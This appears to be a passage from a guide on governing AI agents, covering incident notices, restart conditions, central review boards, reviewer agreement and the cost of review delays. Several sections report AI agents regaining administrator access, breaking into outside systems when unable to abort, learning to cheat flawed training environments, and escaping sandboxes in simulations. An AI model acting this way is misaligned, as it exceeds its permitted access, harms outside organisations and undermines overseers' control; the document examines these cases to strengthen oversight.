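An affected organisation may not know about an incident. When Anthropic contacted the three organisations in its July report, neither of the two it could reach at first had noticed the activity. Anthropic had identified the incidents on a Friday and sent the notices the following Monday. Stolen credentials remain usable over a weekend, so a company should send a short warning as soon as it has credible evidence and add details later.

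OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection by comparing evidence. Before it had proved that its agents were responsible, OpenAI sent Hugging Face the credentials it had found on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Finding another company's credentials in an agent's files is enough reason to call that company.

The first notice should give the times of the activity, the affected accounts and systems, and a contact who can answer questions at any hour. It shouldn't include the full trace, which may contain other organisations' secrets. Irregular recommends agreeing in advance how companies will share transcripts after an incident.

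A company also has to warn others who depend on the same component. OpenAI found the flaw in the package software in early July and reported it to the maker on 6 July, so the maker could protect its other customers. Irregular heard about the incidents from Anthropic on 27 July and notified OpenAI two days later. Contracts with suppliers should set a deadline for such warnings and require the supplier to tell every customer that used the same environment.

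### Conditions for restarting

After OpenAI's restart on 7 July, repairing the known flaw turned out not to be enough. A platform team could require the following before it restarts work:

1. The team can explain what the agent was trying to do, as well as which flaw it used.
2. Someone has tried the old route and looked for others.
3. At least one layer would still hold if the repaired component failed again.
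4. The team has replaced every credential the component could reach and deleted any files that the agents left behind.
5. Other agents and teams that depend on the component have checked for the same problem.
6. The tasks are possible, and the agent can give up.
7. Someone who doesn't need the results has approved the restart.

The fourth condition matters because agents in a later OpenAI run regained administrator access on 19 July using material that earlier agents had left behind. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task, which is a reason to test that the agent can abort.

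Work can restart in stages. After 20 July, OpenAI began approving workloads one by one, with restrictions on their networks, instructions and monitoring, and it didn't automatically clear lower-risk security tests. By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed external evaluations under new rules for its partners, while some high-risk training environments stayed paused pending staff review. Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests and doesn't plan to restore it until it has a new way to contain them, according to a person quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

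The invented organisation could restart the search agent first, since it doesn't change any data, and the refund agent last. On its first day back, the refund agent could handle 20 small refunds while someone watches each tool call. A second alert about the same component should stop the restart automatically, and the team should then recheck all seven conditions.

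## Setting up central review

After a serious incident, someone who doesn't need the results should approve the restart. Ordinary releases also need approval, and they happen far more often. A company with 12 product teams can organise approval in four main ways.

### Who decides

| Arrangement | Who knows most | Who bears the delay | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each product team decides | The team knows its own agent best, but may not know how similar agents have failed | Almost nobody | The team |
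| Peers from another team review | The team knows the agent, and the peer knows the platform | The team waits, and the peer loses working time | The team, though the peer answers for a careless review |
| A central group reviews everything | The group knows most about failures across the company, but little about each agent | Every team, even those whose agents can do little harm | Often unclear, because the team and the group can blame each other |
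| A central group sets the rules and reviews only Tier 3 | The group knows the rules and the riskiest agents | Mainly the Tier 3 teams | The team for its agent, and the group for its rules and decisions |

Letting each team decide whether to release its agent works for one that searches the staff handbook. With the refund agent, the people who want the release would also be judging the evidence for it, and each of the 12 teams would probably apply a different standard.

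DORA, the research programme on software delivery, recommends peer review during development, backed by automated tests. Regulations often require that someone other than the author approve a change, and peer review meets that requirement. DORA warns that members of a central review board may be too far from a change to understand its effects, and that treating every change alike takes attention away from the risky ones. It recommends that the board instead coordinate teams, improve the process and make business decisions, such as how much risk to accept for an earlier release.

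DORA's advice covers changes to IT services in general, which a team can often reverse. Nobody can reliably reverse a refund, so it makes sense for a central group to review the seven Tier 3 agents and leave most other decisions to the teams and their peers.

Reviewers don't suffer from the delays they cause. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that when OpenAI tightened its rules in August 2026, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said people couldn't proceed with their work until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. A central group should therefore publish a deadline for its decisions, such as five working days. If it misses the deadline, the decision should pass to a named executive, and the lack of a reply should never count as approval.

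The product team should also remain responsible after an approval. In September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for training its most advanced models. The senior research managers in charge of a training run would be responsible for its safety argument and for the response to any incident, and both would count in their performance reviews (IT之家, *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则*, 2026).

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

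OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes in detail a central review body called the Safety Advisory Group. The group consists of company leaders and reviews systems that might enable severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. A refund agent poses far less risk, but a smaller company can still copy parts of the procedure.

The group reviews a new or changed deployment if it has a plausible chance of crossing a danger threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the risk. This can include an agent that only employees use, or an old model with significant new features. If it's unclear whether the rules cover a system, the group decides, so that a team can't avoid review by exempting its own system.

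The group reads one report on what the system can do and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and suggest improvements or different conditions for release. Its recommendations are supposed to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. A refusal is much more useful to a product team if it explains what would be enough for approval.

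The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group can't block a release by failing to reach a decision. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the outcome.

This arrangement may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to meet new legal requirements, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or crossing that framework's thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

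The September guidelines would give reviewers more power. Several senior managers would review the safety argument for a training run, and any one of them could veto the run. According to IT之家, they would include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. But a research leader may also be in charge of the run and want it to go ahead, so the vetoes offer little protection unless at least one reviewer has no stake in the result.

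### The review file

A central review group needs the same information about every agent. The platform already holds much of it, so the product team shouldn't have to copy it into a form.

| Item | What the platform fills in or checks | What people must supply or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The last approved wording | What the agent is for, and whether that has changed |
| Owner | Whether the owner and deputy still work at the company and have rehearsed a stop | Whether they understand the agent well enough to answer for it |
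| Permissions | The current list, recent changes and how often the agent used each permission | Whether the purpose justifies each permission |
| Sandbox | The configuration and the latest isolation checks | Whether any difference from a pre-approved configuration matters |
| Evaluation results | Scores, intervals, test configuration and the date on which the team wrote its rules | Whether the tasks cover the most serious harms |
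| Known failures | Failed tasks, past incidents and refused calls | Which failures the team accepts, and why |
| Monitoring plan | Whether a planted error triggers an alert | Who reads the alerts, and what would make them stop the agent |
| Rollback plan | Whether the previous version still runs, and when its model retires | What to do about actions that a rollback can't undo |

The platform should return an incomplete file to the team before anyone reviews it. The platform can check whether an evaluation ran, but not whether the team left out the most important test.

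A complete file may still not explain why the agent is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that such documentation should ideally amount to a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

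A refund team can write a short version. OpenAI's safeguards reports link each way that harm could happen to the measures against it, with evidence that they work, the risk that remains and any limits of the information. For the refund agent, one entry might look like this:

- Harm: a customer gets the same refund twice.
- Safeguards: a unique key for each request, and a check of the payment records before any retry.
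- Evidence: no double payments in 200 deliberately interrupted runs.
- Remaining risk: a clerk pays the refund by phone at the same moment.
- Limits of the evidence: the test payment system answers faster than the real one.

The last line lets the reviewers make a specific request, such as 50 more runs with slow replies, instead of asking for "more testing".

The file should also list the conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may fail. The refund team could write that its argument holds only while the agent's limit is £100, the payment provider's daily limit is in place and clerks refuse at least nine out of ten fake approval requests. The platform can check these conditions and reopen the review when one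 fails.

### Three agents, three routes

The search agent can use the central group's pre-approved configuration for document search. This configuration allows no outbound access, and its tools are read-only and apply the employee's own rights. The platform compares the agent's settings with the configuration, confirms that the agent's evaluation meets the Tier 2 requirements and lets the team release the agent without anyone having to read a file.

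OpenAI similarly reuses earlier work and expects that most deployments may need few safeguards beyond those already in place for previous ones. A flaw in a pre-approved configuration affects every agent that uses it, so the central group should review each configuration yearly and after any related incident.

Version 23 of the coding agent needs a peer review because it adds a tool that reads the build server's logs. The platform runs the regression set, the isolation checks and tests with hostile text in the logs. A developer from another team then reads only what has changed. She notices that build logs sometimes contain passwords and asks for a filter that removes them before the agent reads the logs. Once the filter passes its test, she approves the version in the same system that holds the code, as DORA recommends, so the record of her approval stays with the change.

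The platform should choose the peer reviewer at random from qualified developers. If teams choose their own reviewers, two teams may get used to approving each other's work. A reviewer who isn't sure can pass the question to the central group. Requests for a new outbound destination should always go to the central group, because it approved the sandbox that all the coding agents share.

The refund agent's team submits version 15 to the central group. A security engineer, a finance reviewer and a developer from a different product team read its file. The security engineer finds no problem. The finance reviewer asks what happens when a customer pays part of an order with a gift card, but the evaluation has no such tasks, so the group asks for 30 of them. In two of them, the agent refunds the gift-card payment to the customer's bank card. The team then sends all gift-card orders to clerks and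 resubmits the file.

The group then approves version 15 for both stages of its live trial, on condition that the first stage stays below the team's failure limit, which saves a second meeting. The approval should name the stages it covers, because the risks differ between them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise separates research, where the main task is to contain the model, from internal use and from release to customers.

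### Making decisions consistent

Reviewers will interpret a criterion such as "adequate monitoring" differently, but they are much less likely to disagree about "an alert reaches a named person within 30 minutes". No list of criteria covers every case, so reviewers also need a record of past decisions.

Waseem and colleagues found that companies' early AI trials are often informal and vary between teams, which makes the results hard to compare. Their sandbox stores approval decisions as lasting records that other projects can use as evidence. A review group can treat these records as precedents if each one includes the reason for the decision.

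Suppose the group let an agent cancel orders without a person's approval because staff could restore an order within an hour. Another team then cites this decision to request the same permission for an agent that cancels insurance policies. The reason for the first decision doesn't apply here, because a customer could have an accident while uninsured, and restoring the policy later might not cover it. If an incident shows that a decision was wrong, the group should mark it so that nobody relies on it again.

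To test whether reviewers apply the criteria in the same way, the group can have two of them judge the same 100 files without seeing each other's answers. The results might be as follows:

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 75 | 15 |
| First reviewer refuses | 0 | 10 |

They agree on 85 files, which sounds good. But the first reviewer approves 90% of files and the second approves 75%, so they would often agree even if they decided at random:

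chance agreement = 0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

κ = (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. These reviewers achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The table shows that the second reviewer was stricter in all 15 disagreements, so the two probably rank the files similarly but use different thresholds. Discussing those 15 files should reveal which criterion needs clearer wording.

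Kappa depends on how often reviewers approve files. If two reviewers each approved 90% of files and agreed on 85%, chance agreement would be 82% and kappa only about 0.17. The group should therefore look at the full table as well as kappa. It also needs a large sample. With 100 files, a kappa of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.73, but with 20 files the interval would cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. A company with seven Tier 3 agents won't have 100 recent files, but it can add old and invented ones.

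Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, so the platform team can plant a fault in a few of the invented files, such as a rollback plan that relies on a retired model, and count how many reviewers notice it.

Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it ran an extra oversight process on a sample of its training data and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It stopped running the process routinely, and a recent repeat again flagged nothing. A check that finds nothing may be redundant, or it may be unable to detect faults, so a review group should test it on a planted fault before dropping it.

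### Exceptions, appeals and emergencies

An exception to the review rules needs a reason, a substitute protection and, like an exemption from a single control, an owner and an end date. If the refund team's new monitor isn't ready, for example, the central group could allow the 5% trial for 30 days, provided a clerk checks every payment by hand. On day 31, the gateway would send all refunds back to version 13 unless the group had renewed the exception. The gateway enforces the end date because people would probably forget one that existed only in a document.

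OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions, written in advance, make the exception harder to abuse, but the framework doesn't set an end date for the lower requirements.

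Requests to renew an exception need more scrutiny than first requests, because a temporary arrangement can easily become permanent. When Anthropic extended the deadline for one security project from May to September 2026, it published the new date and explained that it had moved the staff to more urgent security work. It also says it will try not to weaken its goals simply because it can't meet them. A review group can apply the same standard and refuse a renewal if the only reason is that the team hasn't done the work. But if five teams ask for the same exception, the rule may be wrong, or the platform may lack something they all need.

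If the review group refuses an agent, the agent's team should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision. The appeal should identify a factual mistake, a misapplied criterion or a similar case that the group decided differently. The agent stays at its current stage during the appeal.

Product teams will rarely appeal against an approval, so other employees also need a way to object when the group's decisions are too lenient. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible violation of the framework, or ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information.

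The normal process should be fast and reliable enough for urgent changes too, as DORA advises, so that emergencies don't need a separate process with weaker checks. Stopping an agent or reducing its permissions should need no review. If the courier changes its date format and the refund agent begins to reject valid claims, the team can stop the agent immediately while clerks take over.

Returning to the previous version won't help if that version also misreads the new dates. The team then needs an emergency release, which one on-call reviewer could approve after the automated tests pass. The approval might last three days, with a full review before it expires. It should cover only the repair and add no permissions. The group should also count these releases, since a team with one every month is probably using them to avoid the normal review queue.

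### Keeping reviewers independent

Reviewers can't judge a release fairly if their bonus depends on when it ships. Their manager shouldn't be responsible for meeting release targets. In the invented organisation, the central group could report to the finance director or the head of risk, and its members could serve fixed terms.

OpenAI's arrangement is weaker in this respect. Its leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and chair for one-year terms and can overrule their advice. A member who often objects might reasonably worry about not being reappointed. Board oversight helps, but a board committee needs people who can examine the evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that one of OpenAI's sharpest critics was cautiously optimistic about the safety panel led by Zico Kolter, particularly if it could hire its own staff.

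The reviewers also depend on whoever prepares their evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a dispute over a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. A reorganisation that removes the people who run the tests can make a review group ineffective, even if the group keeps its formal powers.

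Outside reviewers are less exposed to such pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Depending on the assessment, the four organizations can examine unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible.

The terms of publication matter as much as the access. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.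 thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

An ordinary company rarely needs outside assessors for a refund agent, but it can give its own reviewers similar protection. An executive who overrules them should have to sign a written reason, kept in the review file with their objection. If the agent then causes the harm they warned about, the executive is accountable.

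## What central review costs and what it buys

Even a well-run review group slows releases, so a company needs to know whether the group prevents enough harm to justify the delay. The largest studies of this question cover conventional software. At many companies, a senior manager or a committee called a change advisory board must approve releases before they reach users.

### Surveys of software teams

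DORA's findings go back to a survey in December 2013. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014) analysed more than 9,200 responses from technical staff in 110 countries. Respondents reported how often their organisations released software, how long a change took to reach users, how quickly service recovered after a failure, and what share of changes failed. Jez Humble, one of the researchers, wrote in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report Is Here* (2014) that, compared with peer review, approval by an outside body significantly slowed delivery and did almost nothing for stability.

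*Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, used the surveys from 2014 to 2017, according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. Johnston (2021), in *What the FCA found when analyzing 1 million production changes*, quotes the book's conclusion that external approval was correlated with slower delivery, less frequent releases and slower recovery, but not with the share of changes that failed. According to the book, external approval is worse than no approval process at all.

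A follow-up, DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), surveyed almost 1,000 people. Respondents whose organisations required an outside body or a senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. DORA again found no evidence that formal approval reduced failures. Its data instead supported the view that extra approvals slow releases, which leads teams to put more changes into each one and makes releases riskier. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group, so explaining the existing rules better may help even if a company changes nothing else.

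The finding about delay is easy to believe, because a release that has to wait for a committee's next meeting will be late. The finding about failures is weaker.

DORA found its respondents through mailing lists, social media and acquaintances. It acknowledges that these respondents probably came from organisations already familiar with DevOps, an approach that joins development with operations and favours small, frequent releases. DORA also surveyed them only once, so the results can't show whether approvals caused poor performance. DORA observes that companies often add approvals after releases go wrong, which would produce the same correlation even if the approvals helped.

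The survey measured failures coarsely too. In 2019, respondents chose from six bands, the lowest being 0 to 15%, so a company whose reviewers cut its failure rate from 10% to 5% would have given the same answer. In 2014, the failure rate didn't correlate with any specific practice, so the lack of a link with approvals is weak evidence about approvals in particular. The 2019 report also says that earlier research had found a negative correlation between heavyweight approval and failure rates, which would mean that heavier approval went with fewer failures. This is probably a slip, since the next paragraph reports no such benefit.

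*Accelerate* compared four arrangements: outside approval of every change, outside approval of high-risk changes only, peer review, and no approval. According to *Chapter 7*, study notes on the book, approving only high-risk changes had no significant correlation with delivery performance. Of the four, that arrangement is closest to central review of Tier 3 agents alone. The book's criticism of outside approval therefore applies mainly to sending all 40 agents to a committee.

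Puppet's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a separate survey, links the most effective change management to automated testing, automated risk mitigation and much less manual approval.

### A million changes at financial firms

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, had better data on failures because it asked for firms' own records. Its *Implementing Technology Change* (February 2021) covers more than one million changes that firms made to live systems in 2019. The main sample was 23 banks, insurers and other financial companies. A good reason to prefer records to self-assessment is that most firms had earlier told the FCA their change management was mature, yet changes were consistently among the top causes of the incidents they reported.

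About 1.6% of all changes caused an incident. For changes that firms classed as major, the rate was 3.8%, or 2,600 incidents from nearly 68,000 changes. Change advisory boards were one of the main controls on major changes, but they approved over 90% of those they reviewed, and some boards rejected nothing all year. The FCA suggests that many boards may do more to schedule changes than to check them.

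Review boards may be useful even though major changes fail more often, since firms send boards the most complex changes. A board can also be useful while approving most changes. If 5% of major changes would fail without a board, a perfect board would reject exactly those and approve the other 95%.

A board that never rejects anything is more worrying. At the average rate, a firm with 1,000 major changes a year would have 38 incidents, and its board would have rejected none of the changes that caused them. The board might still have done some good that a count of rejections doesn't measure, by asking teams to improve or postpone their changes, or by leading them to prepare more carefully because they expected a review.

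The FCA agrees with DORA that small, frequent releases are associated with fewer incidents. But it found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Firms that used DevOps for more of their development had a slightly higher failure rate, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. The FCA also warns that manual testing and peer review are prone to human error, so replacing a board with peer review doesn't remove the need for automated tests.

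The FCA's results are correlations too, and older governance may be a sign of a stable company. "Governance" also covers much more than approval boards. The results suggest that rules people have had time to learn can help, which fits DORA's finding about clearly understood processes.

### What applies to agents

DORA's survey defines a failed change as one that degrades a service and needs a repair. Many of the harms an agent can do wouldn't meet that definition. If version 15 of the refund agent paid some customers £45 instead of £40, the service would keep running and it might be weeks before anyone noticed. If the search agent showed an employee a confidential salary file, its response time would still look good.

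A failure rate also gives every failure the same weight, so a ten-minute outage counts as much as a leak of 10,000 customers' records. Central review of agents is mainly meant to prevent rare, severe harm, and it could do that without changing the overall failure rate. The surveys are therefore poor evidence that such review doesn't work, though they don't show that it works either.

The findings about delay probably do apply to agents, because they depend on how people respond to waiting. If a decision takes three weeks, the refund team has a reason to put a new model, a new tool and rewritten instructions into one version. That version is harder to review, and any fault in it is harder to trace.

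### When new work outruns the reviewers

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing reinforcement-learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. An environment is a practice task with a scoring program, in which a model learns by trial and error. If the scoring program has a flaw, the model can learn to cheat. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case, and faults began to appear faster than the company could fix them.

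In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for roughly a month while it rebuilt the underlying software and its review process, and the environments' owners tested and repaired them. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could return to training.

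A failed-change rate would not have captured most of this, since a training run can finish normally even if one of its environments is flawed. To see how much damage such flaws could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment concentrated the flaws, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the freeze, but it does make a month's delay look reasonable.

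The review still missed some flawed environments, and reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so the reliability of re-certification depends on the people and monitors doing it. Anthropic doesn't say how much the freeze disrupted work. Everyone who wanted to change an environment had to wait, including people whose work had no faults, and more review capacity earlier might have avoided some of the waiting.

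Companies can also respond to a backlog by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output with AI, measured in merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have been added to the main code). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

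| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, compared with early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 by the end, and the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

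The share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that these measures miss incidents, many defects and code that is hard to maintain. Much of the old human review may have had little effect, or the damage may take longer to appear. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so other companies may see smaller increases in output.

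AI-written changes took about 20% longer than other changes to go from first human review to approval or rejection. The company's target didn't reflect this delay or the less thorough reviews. He et al. advise companies to plan review capacity alongside output, set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

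### Why delays grow suddenly

A simple model of a queue explains how reviewers can seem to cope until shortly before they fall far behind. Suppose a central group can handle an average of 10 cases a week. Cases arrive at random, review times vary at random around their average, and the group takes cases in order. The average time from submission to decision, in weeks, is then:

average time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

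If the group reviews a new version of each of the 40 agents every month, about nine cases arrive each week. The last column of the table shows how often the group would miss the deadline of five working days suggested earlier.

| New cases a week | Average time to a decision | Cases that take more than five working days |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1/(10 − 8) = 0.5 weeks | 14% |
| 9 | 1/(10 − 9) = 1 week | 37% |
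| 9.5 | 1/(10 − 9.5) = 2 weeks | 61% |
| 4.75, after pre-approving half of 9.5 | 1/(10 − 4.75) ≈ 0.19 weeks | 0.5% |

Going from eight cases a week to 9.5, an increase of less than a fifth, makes the average delay four times as long because reviewers can't use past idle time to clear new cases. When three cases arrive on a quiet Monday, a group with spare capacity clears them by Tuesday or Wednesday, while a group that is busy 95% of the time is still working on last week's cases and has almost no slack to catch up. Having reviewers idle for a fifth of the week keeps the delay to half a week, though a manager who sees them idle might want to shrink the group.

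Pre-approved configurations help most when the review group is near capacity. In the example, they cut the average delay from two weeks to about a day. This assumes that the cases they remove take as long to review as the rest, but those cases are likely to be the easy ones. If the remaining cases take one and a half times as long as the old average, a decision takes about half a week, which is still far less than two weeks.

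Hiring also shortens the delay. When 9.5 cases arrive each week, raising capacity from 10 cases a week to 11 reduces the delay from two weeks to about five days.

If more cases arrive each week than the group can handle, the queue keeps growing. With 12 new cases a week and capacity for 10, about 20 more cases are waiting after ten weeks. Growth like that in He and colleagues' company can create a growing queue even where a group had ample spare capacity. A group that received five cases a week and could handle 10 would, after the same growth, receive 15.5 and be able to handle 15.

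The model also shows why a company might stop new submissions altogether. If a group can review 10 cases a week and 9.5 new ones arrive, it reduces its backlog by only half a case a week. With 20 extra cases waiting, it needs 40 weeks to catch up, compared with two weeks if nothing new arrives.

### When a review is worth its cost

The value of a review depends on how likely a loss is, how much of that risk the review removes and how large the loss would be. Suppose an American company's new agent version has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million loss, and a review would halve that chance:

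value of review = 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The review costs $6,500, with $1,500 for staff time and $5,000 for delaying the release by a week. It is worth 1% of the possible loss, so it is worth doing if that loss is more than $650,000. If the possible loss were $20,000, the review would be worth only $200, and the company would spend more than 30 times as much as it saved.

A longer queue can make a review cost more than it is worth. If the company's reviewers receive nine cases a week and can handle 10, the delay is one week, as in the example. If they receive 9.5, the delay is two weeks and the total cost is $11,500, which is more than the $10,000 that the review is worth. Reviewing harmless agents adds to this delay for the agents that need review. If the company pre-approves half of the 9.5 cases, the cost falls to about $2,450, and reviews become worthwhile for any possible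 loss above about $245,000.

The 2% is an estimate. If the true chance is 1%, the review in the first example is worth $5,000 and no longer pays for itself. The calculation is most useful for clear cases, such as a possible loss of $20,000 or $10 million. For losses in between, the company has to use its judgement and should lean towards review if the loss could threaten its survival.

The loss should also include harm to people outside the company. If a faulty agent exposes customers' addresses, the company may pay little while the customers face years of fraud attempts. A company that leaves this harm out of its calculation will do too little review.

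Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, asks a related question: how reliable AI-written work has to be before people can stop checking it. In his example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there. Repairing it takes 10 minutes, but an error that reaches a user costs 600. Catching one therefore saves 590 minutes. If a share q of drafts contain an error, the first minute of checking finds one with a probability of about q/5, so it is worth spending only if:

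q × 590/5 > 1, or q > 0.85%

A company can't find q on a product page. Lijo calculates that it would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%. The same number applies if all the times are in hours, which is more realistic for an agent. The seven Tier 3 agents in the invented organisation, at one version a month each, would produce 84 a year, so reaching 352 without an error would take more than four years. A change of model during that time might make the earlier results irrelevant. A year without problems is therefore not a good reason to stop reviewing these agents.

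Lijo's model also suggests that when errors are common, it's better to check too much than too little. If more than about 8.5% of drafts contain an error, a person who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the effect of missed errors, while someone who overestimates it tenfold loses only seven.

He tested part of this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each AI-written brief. When he told it that the drafting model made a tenth as many errors as it really did, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The result doesn't apply directly to people, but companies that replace human reviewers with automated ones shouldn't describe the agent as reliable in the reviewer's instructions.

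### Replacing the invented numbers

A company can collect its own figures for these calculations from the review system, the registry and its incident records.

| Figure | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Arrivals and capacity | Cases submitted each week, and cases finished in weeks when work is always waiting | Files that come back for a second look also take time |
| Delay | Time from a complete file to a decision for each risk tier, with the slowest tenth shown separately | A good average can hide one release that waited six weeks |
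| Staff time | Hours that reviewers and the product team spend on each case | Teams may forget the hours they spent preparing the file |
| Cost of a week's delay | The team's estimate before submission, compared later with what the release saved | A team in a hurry may exaggerate |
| Chance of a serious failure | Incidents and near misses per release, including releases that skipped review | A rare failure may not occur for years |
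| Share of faults that review catches | Planted faults, and real faults that the automated tests had missed | Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones |
| Size of the loss | The full cost of past incidents, including customers' losses | The worst incident may not have happened yet |

DORA also recommends measuring what share of low-, medium- and high-risk changes need manual approval. If half of the Tier 1 releases still wait for a person, the pre-approved configurations aren't reducing manual approval as much as they should. DORA suggests asking team members whether they know every step from submission to acceptance, which the company can do with a short survey. The company should also count the changes in each version, because a rising number is a sign that teams are bundling work to avoid the queue.

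The share of risk that review removes is the hardest figure to obtain. The company could, in principle, randomly assign half of its releases to central review and half to peer review, then compare failure rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, it would need about 2,300 releases in each group, which would take almost ten years at 480 releases a year. The company would also have to release some dangerous agents without central review, so only releases near the boundary between tiers would be suitable for the trial.

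Planted faults give a quicker estimate. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. The $6,500 review pays for itself if it removes at least 32.5% of the risk, so even a 36% catch rate would be just enough. This holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as real ones and would have caused similar losses. Reviewers can keep a list of real faults from past cases for the platform team to disguise and reuse.

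The company also needs to measure how carefully people review. Useful measures include the share of approvals with a written comment, how long reviewers keep a file open, and how often a second reader disagrees with a reviewer's decision to dismiss an automated warning. None of these should become a target by itself. Rewarding fast decisions will lead to more approvals without comment, and rewarding rejections gives reviewers a reason to refuse good releases. An approval rate above 90% is no cause for concern if reviewers still catch most of the planted faults.
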